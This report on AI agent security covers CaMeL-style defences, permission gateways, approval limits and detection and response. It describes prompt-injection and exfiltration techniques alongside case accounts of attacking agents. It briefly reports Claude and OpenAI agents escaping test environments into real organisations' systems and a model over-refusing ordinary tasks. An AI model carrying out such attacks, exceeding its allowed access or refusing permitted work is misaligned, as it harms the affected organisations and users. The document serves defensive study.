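Caution can also make a model less useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, with no attack present. That count must include refusals in any of the set-ups they tested, because the model completed 67 of the tasks when it ran without added defences. The researchers suspect the model recognised the test as one for prompt injection, in which case it might refuse less in real use.

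Filters look for prompt injections in what a model reads or writes. Determined attackers have defeated many of the published filters, but they are still worth having because they stop low-effort attacks. In *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, recommends using filters alongside fixed controls rather than relying on detection alone.

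*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats any program it runs. A checker outside the model must see every action before it happens and permit or refuse it. Even a model under an attacker's full control can then do only what the checker's rules allow, so the system's security depends heavily on those rules.

### CaMeL: two models and an interpreter

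The most developed design of this kind is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two language models. A privileged model plans the task without seeing any untrusted content, while a quarantined model reads that content but has no tools. CaMeL adds an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against a policy.

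Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, goes through DeepMind's own example. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. Without an attack, the request runs roughly like this:

1. The privileged model reads the request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language: find the notes, extract the document's name, extract Bob's address, fetch the document, send it to the address.
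2. The interpreter fetches the notes but doesn't show them to the privileged model.
3. The interpreter gives the notes to the quarantined model, which returns a name and an address. The program specifies the form of each answer, so the model can't return a paragraph where the program expects an address.
4. The interpreter stores both answers with tags that record their source and who may read them. It fetches the document, which has tags of its own.
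5. Before it sends anything, the interpreter applies the policy for email. If the policy already counts Bob's address as trusted, the document goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user first.

The tags are the "capabilities" in CaMeL's full name, Capabilities for Machine Learning. Unlike Hardy's capabilities, which granted access like keys, these are labels that the interpreter checks before deciding where the data may go.

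Suppose an outsider who can edit the notes has added an instruction to forward the user's whole mailbox to him. An ordinary agent might follow it. In CaMeL, only the quarantined model reads the instruction, and it has no way to forward anything. The program contains no step for forwarding mail, and text in the notes cannot add one.

A cleverer attacker changes the data without changing the plan. He adds a line to the notes that gives his own address as Bob's new one. The quarantined model returns that address in the correct format, and the program sends the document there. Willison acknowledges that his original design doesn't prevent this. CaMeL's interpreter records that the address came from the notes and, because the address isn't trusted, refuses to send the document or asks the user.

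Some attacks remain possible. A hurried user may approve an address that looks like Bob's. The attacker could also change the document's name, so that Bob receives a different file that the policy allows him to read. And if the user asks only for a summary of the notes, the attacker can make the summary false, because displaying text to the user breaks no rule.

### What it costs in completed tasks

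Published assessments differ widely on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with "comparable task performance". In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. That low figure deserves some caution because the test used an adapted version of CaMeL's software and the paper presents a rival defence, SecureClaw, which completed 59 tasks in the same comparison.

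The tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest that much of the disagreement comes from the choice of model. These are their results on the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with every agent running CaMeL separately:

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks succeeding, no defence | Attacks succeeding, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
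| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

GPT-4.1 was the most vulnerable without CaMeL, but completed only half as many tasks with it. CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's task success by 13 points and made no difference against these attacks, although it might against better ones. On the 45 tasks that Fable 5 never refused, CaMeL reduced its success rate only from 91.1% to 84.4%. Training probably doesn't explain Flash Lite's low attack success rate, since a model that fails at most ordinary tasks will often fail at the attacker's task too.

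The table also makes CaMeL look better than it should, because the researchers ran it without security policies. That setup protected the plan but not the data, so an attacker who swapped Bob's address would have succeeded. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on the policy checks halves the number of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completes. Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date, which Willison doubts that ordinary users can do.

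Most of the failures have the same cause as the protection, which is that the privileged model fixes its plan before any model has read the data. If an email contains a question that needs another search, an ordinary agent runs the search, but CaMeL can't unless the plan already allowed for it. Stronger models lose less performance, presumably because their plans cover more of these cases. The privileged model also needs to be given the format of each tool's output in advance, so developers must document it for every tool.

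The difficulty grows with the length of the task. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL's design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its plans average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five and four for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. The design suits a support assistant that handles refunds and address changes much better than an agent that must navigate unfamiliar programs.

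### Gaps between agents and in the tracking

CaMeL protects a single agent, and its protection can fail when agents pass work to each other, even if each one uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with a coordinating agent, one that read a database and one that sent messages. They asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, and planted an instruction in the database to also email the data to an outsider.

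The first two agents correctly treated the database's contents as data. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the third agent. That agent treated the request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added the email to its plan. Every attack that still succeeded against CaMeL in the AgentDojo tests worked this way.

The repair splits each request between agents into instructions, which the receiving agent's planning model reads, and data, which it doesn't. The interpreter rejects any request whose instructions depend on a tool's output. This stopped the remaining attacks but lowered the share of tasks completed, from 73.2% to 66.0% with GPT-5.5 and from 38.1% to 24.7% with GPT-4.1.

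CaMeL's data tracking also has gaps. Garby and colleagues describe a program that changes a setting only if a customer's balance is low. CaMeL labels the setting as secret only when the program changes it, so a high balance leaves the setting unlabelled, and anyone who sees it unchanged can tell that the balance is high. They also found that information can leak when CaMeL retries a blocked plan, because each refusal reveals a little about the secret that caused it. An attacker can't write the plan and would usually have to wait for one with a suitable flaw. These leaks are therefore a less pressing danger than a swapped address, but they weaken the claim to firm guarantees.

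One defense is a small programming language for agents in which the tracking covers every operation, with computer-checked proofs. An agent written in it resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs on the banking tasks, and it completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did when CaMeL ran without its policies.

Another extension, *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), checks the plan before any tool runs. It maps every path the program could take and tests the map against rules about the order of steps. On the imaginary marketplace, a rule might require every path to check who owns an order before issuing a refund. If a path breaks the rule, the planning model receives that path as a counterexample and tries again. The method sometimes rejects safe plans because it simplifies loops. Checking the plan first avoids wasting work on a task that would be stopped partway, and avoids leaving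 an order half changed.

### Least privilege in practice

Most companies won't rebuild their agents around CaMeL soon, but they can reduce the permissions of their existing agents. The simplest step is to grant permissions by task. The Frontier Model Forum notes that users of the Model Context Protocol can allow or block particular tools for one task, or grant one-time access to sensitive information. Some developers also offer a "logged out" mode for browsing, in which the agent can't misuse the user's accounts because it has no access to them.

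If a model chooses a task's permissions after reading untrusted text, an attacker can influence the choice. The permissions should therefore be based on the user's request, but requests change during a conversation. Christodorescu and colleagues consider clearing everything the agent has read and starting again with new permissions, which is secure but loses useful work. They regard the general problem as unsolved. A platform's support assistant is an easier case, because it does perhaps a dozen kinds of job, and a developer can write the permissions for each by hand.

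The rules also have to apply at a level where different actions can be told apart. A browsing agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, and the same click may open a page or pay for a holiday. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system, ceLLMate, that instead checks the messages a browser sends to websites, where a purchase looks different from a page view.

Giving tokens a short lifetime limits how long a thief can use them. If Drift tokens had expired after an hour, one found in an old backup would have been useless. A fresh token would still have been enough for the three-minute export from Cloudflare, and expiry does little if the thief also takes the refresh token. Short lifetimes therefore work best with narrow scopes, which limit what a thief can do while the token is valid.

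If an AI system acts with the permissions of the user making the request, rather than the company's or those of a shared role like Amazon's default one, a stranger in a support chat can't use it to reach other people's data. But a user's permissions can still be far too broad for a task. When a finance director asks her AI assistant only to find a free hour in her calendar, it shouldn't be able to approve invoices just because she can.

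A sandbox restricts which files and networks an agent can reach, but it usually can't detect misuse of the routes it permits. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent with permission to send email, which an attacker can use to send secrets in an ordinary-looking message. To catch this, a company needs rules about which data may go to whom, but such rules prevented CaMeL from completing many tasks.

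### Narrowing authority at each handover

When one agent delegates work to another, OAuth can record who acted for whom, but the record doesn't reduce anyone's permissions. Muruaga proposes reducing permissions automatically at every step. In this design, a gateway between the agents and their tools holds a signed statement of what the current session may do and calculates the new limits, so no model is involved in setting them.

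Each agent's authority, or scope, has four parts: the resources it may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D), and the combinations of actions forbidden to it (X). When an agent with scope 1 delegates to an agent whose role allows scope 2, the second agent works with:

(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

When one agent passes a task to another, the receiving agent may use only the permissions that both agents have, and must respect the prohibitions on both. Suppose a marketplace's support assistant may read and refund one buyer's orders, and passes a refund to a payments agent that can issue refunds and payouts for everyone. For this task, the payments agent can only refund that buyer's orders. An attacker who has taken over the support assistant therefore can't obtain a payout by sending the payments agent a persuasive message.

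The session also has budgets that limit, for instance, irreversible actions and total potential damage. Whatever earlier agents have used still counts against agents further down the chain, so an attacker can't get a new budget by creating another agent. Muruaga proves from these two rules that the possible damage never grows from one agent to the next, though it may stay the same if a company sets all its scopes equally wide.

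The forbidden combinations consist of actions that are harmless separately. An agent is allowed to read confidential files and to send external email, but once it has done one, the gateway blocks the other for the rest of the session. This is similar to avoiding Willison's lethal trifecta, except that the gateway enforces the restriction while the agent works, rather than a developer building it into the agent's design.

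Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call into the agent's work after its first proper step, so that the test of the gateway wouldn't depend on whether a model resisted the attack. The gateway cut the success rate of data theft and fraudulent payments from between 75% and 100%, depending on the setting, to zero. The rate for destructive actions fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, and for other manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. Most of the remaining successes were unwanted calendar entries, which the rules couldn't distinguish from other changes that the task allowed.

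The result depends heavily on the list of forbidden combinations. On a second benchmark, the gateway blocked all 544 attempts at data theft with the full list, but let 39.9% through when one pair was removed. An attacker can also have the agent read a file in one session and send it in the next, because the gateway tracks actions only within the current session. One independent researcher designed both the defence and the adaptive attacks on it, and nobody has reported results from using it in a company.

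The gateway doesn't check the details of an action, either. On the same second benchmark, 60.4% of attacks that needed only a single permitted action got through. Instagram's tool lacked this kind of check. It was supposed to send reset links, but it sent them to the wrong address. Scopes and budgets can't replace code that compares the address in a request with the one on file.

### When a person has to approve

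Some actions are too risky to leave to rules, so companies often require a person to confirm them. Confirmation works best when the action is rare and hard to undo, and the person can judge it from what is on the screen. A seller who sees "Send future payouts to a new account ending in 4471?" knows at once whether she has changed banks, but an office worker asked to approve the image request in EchoLeak would have had no way to judge it.

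The confirmation has to come from outside the conversation with the model, because other text may override an instruction to "always ask before deleting". In AgentForger, the builder could switch approvals off when told to. Muruaga's gateway scores each proposed action on how irreversible it is, how much damage it could do and how sensitive the data is. Above a set threshold, it requires an approval token that works once, for that action with those exact details, so an attacker can't get a $20 refund approved and then use the approval for a $2,000 one.

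An approval rule also guards against only the actions it covers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not before running a common network-testing command. Looking up an internet address for that command could carry a secret to an attacker's server, so the data could leave without an approval request.

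If a system asks for approval of every action, people get into the habit of saying yes. Willison points out that even experts make mistakes when they are tired, and mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged. The Frontier Model Forum warns that approvals which people click through may create only an illusion of oversight, and that nobody can sensibly review every output when many agents work in parallel. It also lists the effect of this fatigue among the questions that need research, so the advice to limit approval requests is based more on experience with other warnings than on measurements of AI agents.

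A company could reduce the habit by allowing routine actions within fixed limits and asking staff to approve only the exceptions. If the marketplace's staff had to confirm 2,000 small refunds a day at five seconds each, the work would take nearly three hours and catch very little. With only ten large refunds a day to confirm, they would have time to open each order and perhaps call the buyer.

### What a limit is worth: the refund example

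The effect of fixed limits is easy to calculate. Suppose the marketplace's assistant can issue refunds of up to $50, at a rate of 100 an hour, and an attacker finds a way to trigger them. If nobody notices for 10 days, the possible loss is:

$50 × 100 refunds × 24 hours × 10 days = $1,200,000

The marketplace then sets a limit of 200 refunds a day and arranges its monitoring so that staff notice such a fraud within one day:

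$50 × 200 refunds × 1 day = $10,000

Together, the two changes make the loss 120 times smaller, and they contribute about equally. The daily limit alone would reduce it to $100,000, and faster detection alone would reduce it to $120,000. Neither change requires the assistant to recognise a lie. The loss figures are upper bounds because they assume that every refund in the period is fraudulent and that the marketplace recovers none of the money.

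The payment service has to enforce the limit and count all refunds together. If the limit applied separately to each conversation or agent, an attacker would open more conversations or look for another agent. The service also has to limit the total refunded for each order, because an attacker could otherwise avoid the $50 ceiling by splitting a $500 refund into ten.

An attacker can exploit a hard limit of 200 refunds a day by using them all up early in the morning, so that honest buyers get none until midnight. It is better to pass requests above the limit to staff, who will also notice that the queue is unusually long. The right limit depends on the normal number of refunds. A marketplace that makes 60 refunds on an ordinary day and 150 after a holiday can use a limit of 200, but one that makes 1,900 a day will need a higher limit and must accept a larger possible loss.

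### Whether tight limits make agents useless

Companies gave agents broad access because an assistant that has to ask before every step saves no time. In tests with Muruaga's gateway in place, the share of tasks completed by an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved the actions that needed only approval. A real person would not always be available to approve them.

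But much of the access in the attacks described earlier had little legitimate use, such as the Cline bot's access to the command line or Drift's bulk access to support cases. A company can often find such permissions by comparing what an agent is allowed to do with the actions recorded in its logs, and removing them disrupts almost no work. Limits on quantity also cause little disruption, because normal work rarely reaches them.

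The loss in performance also varies by task. In Muruaga's tests, travel tasks lost four points under the strict rules and none when a person could approve actions, while banking tasks lost 18.8 points under the strict rules and 10 with approval. The difference between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 suggests that better planning models should reduce the loss from designs like CaMeL further, but companies that run their agents on cheap models to save money won't benefit.

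The objection is strongest for a general assistant that works for one person all day. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an agent that updates a calendar every day from the owner's inbox. If the owner has to renew its access every morning, she may as well update the calendar herself. She could reasonably give the agent standing permission to read her mail and write to her calendar, provided that it can't send anything to other people, including calendar invitations. If she also wants it to answer strangers' emails using her private files, it has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. She then has to check its replies herself, restrict whom it can write to, or accept the risk that it will send a stranger a reply she would never have sent.

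## Detecting and responding to attacks on AI systems

Limiting an AI agent's permissions reduces what an attacker can do with it, but a company still has to detect the attack and stop it. In December 2026, the AI search company Perplexity described a failed attack on its systems. The same attacker had broken into two other companies, so Perplexity's defences can be compared with defences that failed.

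### The attack on Perplexity

The attacker used an AI agent to look for cloud credentials. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026), the goal was to use Amazon Bedrock, a service through which companies rent AI models from several makers. The agent ran on Cairn, an open-source security-testing tool that turns one goal into a long series of tasks. In one campaign, a single agent created 276 further tasks over 19.5 hours. Perplexity found that the agent had marked 37 approaches as dead ends, but that later tasks returned to 19 of them to start something new.

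Perplexity's products fetch web pages for users, so its servers request addresses that strangers supply. The attacker tried to make the servers fetch the internal address that returns cloud keys, as Zenity's researchers had done in AgentCorruption.

Perplexity Computer, an agent platform that Perplexity sells and also uses to sort alerts and watch its application logs, gave the first sign of the attack on 2 November 2026. Infobae's *Un agente de vigilancia de Perplexity bloquea el ataque de una IA* (2026) reports that it flagged a large number of new accounts that were working through the company's programming interfaces and entering suspicious addresses into features that fetch links. The attacker had created the first accounts between 24 and 28 October and had probed slowly at first, apparently without setting off an alarm. On 2 November the attacking agent sent about 48,000 requests in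 13 minutes, or about 60 a second.

According to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026), the AI agent that targeted Perplexity signed up for a new account whenever it reached the request limit on the old one, using more than 40 accounts and about 290 proxy addresses. No single account showed the whole attack, but Perplexity connected the accounts through their disposable email addresses and the servers they shared.

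In a statement quoted by Help Net Security, Perplexity credits two ordinary controls with blocking the attack, though Infobae credits Perplexity Computer. One control checked every address before a server fetched it. The attacker tried domain names that pointed to a harmless machine during the check and to an internal one a moment later, but this failed because Perplexity checked the address at the moment of connection. The other control, authorisation, refused requests for administrators' functions and other customers' data. The agent also guessed more than 3,300 names of files that might hold secrets in the company's cloud storage, but opened no private files.

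The attack would therefore have failed even if nobody had noticed it, and detecting it mainly helped other companies. During the attack, Perplexity's staff traced the attacker's server and found more than 10,000 publicly readable files on it. Some of these showed intrusions in progress at two other companies, which Perplexity warned on 4 November, according to NDTV Profit's *'13 Minutes, 48,000 Requests'* (2026).

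At the first of these companies, the agent found a customer's OAuth token in a code repository's history. Somebody had deleted the token from the current code but never revoked it. The agent used it to take administrator control of that customer's workspace, and obtained temporary Amazon credentials there. At the second company, it logged in through a demonstration system's management interface, which had been left open to the internet. It installed a program that ran its commands for 15 hours, and collected stored passwords and more cloud credentials.

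In both intrusions, the agent got in through a mistake that a routine search can find, without having to defeat a strong defence. One company had left a leaked token valid, and the other had left an interface open. The agent still didn't get the Bedrock access it was sent for. The first company's credentials lacked permission to use the service, and the second company's systems rejected the agent's attempts to reach it.

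Almost all of this comes from Perplexity, which benefits if its own product is seen to have raised the alarm. Its account of the other two companies relies on files that the attacker's agent wrote, and Perplexity warns that agents can misread responses and overstate their progress. Neither company has been publicly named.

### What to record

Perplexity's logs were useful partly because they included failures. Amazon's audit log showed 3,681 unsuccessful file lookups over 14 hours, which no ordinary user would produce. An agent that an attacker has steered may not fail at anything, however, so its owner needs to record more than requests and errors. Suppose the imaginary marketplace's payout agent changes a seller's bank account. A useful record of that change would include:

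- which agent acted, and in which session, because a log that names only a shared role can't distinguish the payout agent from the public support assistant;
- for whom it acted, whether a named finance employee, a seller or a schedule that someone set up earlier;
- on what input, meaning every message, document and memory note that the model had read, with the source of each;
- with which permission, meaning the token, its scopes and any approval that a person gave.

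With all four, an investigator can tell that nobody asked for the change and that the new account number came from a note in the agent's memory. Without the input, she can tell only that an authorised agent made an authorised change.

Companies seem especially likely to leave the input out of their logs. In 2024 the security company Permiso investigated several cases in which thieves had used stolen Amazon credentials to run models on Bedrock. Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024) reports that none of the victims had turned on full logging. By default the logs left out prompts and outputs, so the victims could tell that somebody was using their accounts but not for what.

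The Frontier Model Forum suggests recording an agent's activity in the software that runs its tool calls, since every action passes through that software. The agent shouldn't be able to alter the record, because an agent steered by an attacker could use broad permissions to delete its own log, much as the thieves in the Drift breach deleted their export jobs.

A full record makes it possible to reconstruct even a long intrusion. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and worked there for two and a half days. Akamai, a network security company, counts 17,600 recorded actions. Hugging Face used these records to publish a timeline of the intrusion, including its own mistakes.

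A log of everything an AI agent reads contains copies of private data such as email, which gives attackers a reason to steal it. A company can store a pointer to each document instead of its text, but an attacker can then destroy the evidence by editing or deleting the document. The Frontier Model Forum lists privacy-preserving monitoring among the problems that still need research.

Detecting attacks also requires someone to read the logs. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reports that a review of stored test transcripts found three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet and entered a real organisation's systems. Anthropic published this nine days after OpenAI disclosed a similar escape. Two of the three organisations told Anthropic they hadn't noticed anything, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models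 hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

### When misuse looks like ordinary work

An agent that an attacker has steered still uses its own account, tools and granted permissions. Many of the usual warning signs are things people seldom do, such as logging in from a data centre at three in the morning and opening 500 files in a minute, but an agent may do this every night as part of its normal work. The Frontier Model Forum warns that monitoring designed around human actions may be insufficient for agents that run long tasks and pass work to each other.

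Perplexity's attacker was easier to detect than EchoLeak because it was an outsider that sent tens of thousands of requests, and nearly all the important ones failed. EchoLeak needed only one image request, which would have succeeded. A company that can detect a high-volume attack from outside may be unable to detect one like EchoLeak.

A usage baseline is a record of what a particular agent normally does. If the marketplace's catalogue agent usually deletes between 10 and 60 listings a night, its owner can set an alarm that pauses the agent at 200, long before it deletes 4,000. Baselines work better for agents with one narrow job than for a general assistant, whose work changes with every request. They also miss patient attackers. Perplexity's attacker went unnoticed while it worked slowly.

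Alerts on rare actions work even when an attack produces little activity. Very few agents have a good reason to turn off their own approval requests, create another agent, add a schedule or send data to an address that nobody in the company has used before. AgentForger did most of these within minutes. The victim's permissions allowed each step, but an administrator alerted to an agent that had approvals off and ran every five minutes would probably have looked into it.

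Decoy credentials are keys or passwords that look real but have no legitimate use, so any attempt to use one is suspicious. A company can leave them where thieves look, such as in old code, support tickets or an agent's runtime environment. A decoy in the first company's repository might have exposed the attacker as soon as the agent tried it. The alarm should go off only when someone uses the decoy, since an agent doing legitimate work will read whatever is in a folder it searches.

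Permiso tested how quickly thieves find such keys by leaking one of its own on GitHub on 25 June 2024. Attackers tried it within minutes. According to SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers*, heavy use came about 40 days later, when someone ran more than 75,000 prompts through the account in two days, mostly for a sexual role-play service. Amazon had told Permiso about the leak on the first day but didn't apply its restrictions for compromised keys until 1 August, and they don't seem to have prevented the heavy use. Amazon objected that the test ignored good security practice, since Permiso had left the key active on purpose, but a real owner who overlooked the warning would have suffered the same misuse and received a large bill.

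Decoys catch only attackers who go looking for credentials. A fraudster who persuades a support assistant to change one payout account never touches them.

### A thousand false alarms

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a platform's agents take one million actions a day, of which 10 are malicious. A detector catches 99% of malicious actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones. On an average day it produces:

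10 × 0.99 = 9.9 true alarms

999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

If an analyst needs five minutes for each alarm, the day's alarms take 84 hours, which is full-time work for ten or eleven people. Because only about one alarm in a hundred comes from a real attack, these analysts would soon start closing alarms without much thought.

Even a detector that caught all 10 attacks would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.001% would reduce that to about 10 a day, so half of all alarms would be real. But detectors that read natural language rarely get close to that rate, and an attacker who can try different wordings will look for ones the detector misses.

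Examining fewer actions is usually easier. Suppose 2,000 of the million actions change payment details, approval settings or access rights, and eight of the 10 malicious actions are among them. Applied only to those 2,000, the same detector would raise about eight true alarms and two false ones. It would miss the other two malicious actions, which is acceptable if fixed limits keep the damage from them small.

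A company can also group alarms, so that Perplexity's staff, for example, could investigate a single campaign instead of examining 40 accounts or 48,000 requests one by one. The platform can ask users to confirm doubtful actions rather than send every alarm to an analyst. A thousand extra confirmations among a million actions will bother very few people.

Perplexity had an AI agent sort its alerts, which is probably the cheapest way to get through a thousand a day. But the logs contain text written by attackers, who can plant instructions for the agent there, just as a scammer can in an advert that an AI reviews. Letting the agent change the order in which people see alerts is safer than letting it close them.

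### Stopping a compromised agent

If the marketplace learns that an attacker has been steering its payout agent, the order of its response matters, because some steps are useless or even harmful if taken before others.

1. Stop the agent. An administrator pauses it with a control outside the chat, including any scheduled or half-finished runs, and saves a copy of its memory and settings. A request to the agent to stop would be unreliable, since the attacker's text may still be in its prompt.
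2. Revoke its tokens. This includes refresh tokens and every other key that the agent could read where it ran. Somebody should then try the old tokens to make sure that they no longer work, because a management page can be wrong, as it was at Cline.
3. Inspect its memory and scheduled tasks, along with its approval settings and any agents it created or sent messages to. The staff should remove what came from the attacker, or go back to a copy from before the attack.
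4. Reverse its actions. The log provides a list of changes, such as altered bank accounts and issued refunds, and staff undo them one at a time. If they did this before the third step, another agent with the same poisoned note could simply make the changes again.
5. Notify the sellers, partner companies and authorities affected.

Notification comes last because a company needs to know what happened before it can tell people accurately, but the company shouldn't wait until every other step is finished. Salesloft revoked the Drift tokens six days before customers learned that they also had to replace the passwords in their support tickets. A short early warning that names the credentials at risk is more useful than a complete report a month later. Perplexity warned the other two companies two days after its own first alert, while the attacker was still creating accounts.

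Perplexity could safely watch its attacker for a while because every attempt was failing, but the owner of an agent that is sending out real money can't delay a response to learn more about the attack.

Deleting the agent deals with only part of the first step, even if it looks faster. Stolen tokens keep working after the agent is gone. Schedules may belong to the platform rather than the agent, other agents may share its memory, and any change to a seller's bank account remains in place. At the second company Perplexity describes, the attacker had installed a separate program that would have kept running regardless of what happened to the account used to install it. Deletion may also destroy the memory and settings that would show how the attacker got in.

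Some damage can't be reversed. The marketplace can restore a listing, and may be able to recover a payment if it acts within hours, but it can't take back a message or make a stolen customer list secret again. For espionage, the fourth step therefore consists mostly of making the stolen information less useful, for instance by changing any passwords it contains.

### Twelve hours at Anthropic

In October 2026, The Washington Post first reported that AI agents run by Cathedral, a young US security company, had found a way into some of Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. The newspaper based its story on Cathedral's own report. Cathedral's founders had worked for the Department of Government Efficiency, a body that the US government set up to cut spending.

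UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours* calls the work authorised testing, which is broadly right, though the two companies disagree about whether Cathedral stayed within its authorisation. Anthropic invites outside researchers to look for flaws and pays them for what they find, and Cathedral reported its results through that programme. Anthropic says Cathedral broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with accepted practice.

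The agents got in through flaws in other companies' business software that Anthropic used. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that they reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It says Cathedral did not reach source code, the models themselves or customers' conversations with Claude. There is no sign that anyone used the flaws to cause harm.

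Before the breach that took less than 12 hours, Cathedral's researchers had spent several days on Anthropic's own software without success. TechRadar reports that they then switched from people to AI agents, while the business magazine Inc. Russia relays Anthropic's account that they switched from Anthropic's software to other companies'. If both changes happened at once, nobody can say how much of the speed came from the agents and how much from an easier target. TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi* cites security researchers who favour the easier target as the explanation and blame poor basic security practices around third-party software rather than a sophisticated AI attack. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, called the finding serious and thought that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

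Both companies also have an interest in how the story is told. Cathedral sells cybersecurity to the US government, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when it accused Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security.

Anthropic says that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral's report and that it cut off access the same day. That is much faster than Salesloft's five months or the six weeks at Instagram, but it may still be too slow for an attack that takes less than 12 hours. If an intrusion starts at 6 p.m. and the security staff read their alerts at 9 a.m., the attacker can finish three hours before anyone looks. A company that expects such attacks needs someone on call at night, or software that automatically suspends a token or pauses an agent when a decoy or a rare action sets off an alarm.

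Anthropic disconnected the affected services and reconnected them only after the suppliers confirmed their repairs. This was safer than reconnecting early, which Salesloft had requested.

### Looking for flaws first

A company can also search its own systems for flaws before an attacker does. Perplexity recommends that companies run AI agents against their own code and internet-facing systems to find leaked secrets and open interfaces. Both of the other companies in its account had a flaw of this kind. The search costs little, and people can easily check the results, for example by testing whether a leaked key works.

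Flaws in an agent's behaviour are harder to search for. To find them, developers use automated attackers that try many wordings of a planted instruction, then train the model on the attempts that succeeded. The Frontier Model Forum expects repeated rounds of this training to make models more robust over time, but notes that many agent security problems still have no standard test. Results from different developers are therefore hard to compare.

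Outside reviewers can examine an AI system's design for data paths that should not exist, whatever wording an attacker might use. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes the security company's review of Perplexity's AI browser. The reviewers divided the system into two zones: the user's machine, which holds browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which hold chat sessions. They then examined each tool that moves data between the zones, such as those that fetch pages or search the browsing history. This pointed them to routes by which a planted instruction might extract private data from accounts where the user was logged in.

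Bounties bring in more testers than a company could hire, but they need precise rules. The dispute with Cathedral shows that if a tester doesn't report everything it opened, the company has to investigate the test as though it were a real intrusion. The rules should state whether suppliers' software is included, how much data a tester may read to demonstrate a flaw, and which records its agents must keep and hand over.

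Finding flaws is also of limited use if nobody fixes them. Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that the security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol. In controlled experiments, its researchers got past security checks in software from Amazon Web Services. Developers had fixed the five flaws Alt Security made public, but many of the dozens it reported privately were still unfixed.

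Deadlines for publishing flaws put pressure on vendors, and these deadlines are getting shorter. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces that the company will publish serious flaws it finds in other companies' software 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, and other flaws after 45. The change applies to reports from 1 January 2027. Anthropic argues that the old deadline was based on the assumption that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw soon, but that now, if one AI model can find a flaw, another probably will too. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws, will also move to 30 days in January 2028. It will apply one deadline to all flaws because it believes severity doesn't affect how likely attackers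 are to find them.

A short deadline protects users only if the vendor can meet it, because publishing a flaw before it is fixed also informs attackers. Anthropic acknowledges the extra pressure on software maintainers and promises to include a patch with its reports where it can. OpenAI repaired AgentForger quickly, but a strict 30-day deadline would have made the details of ZombieAgent, EchoLeak and AgentCore's broad default permissions public before those flaws were fixed.
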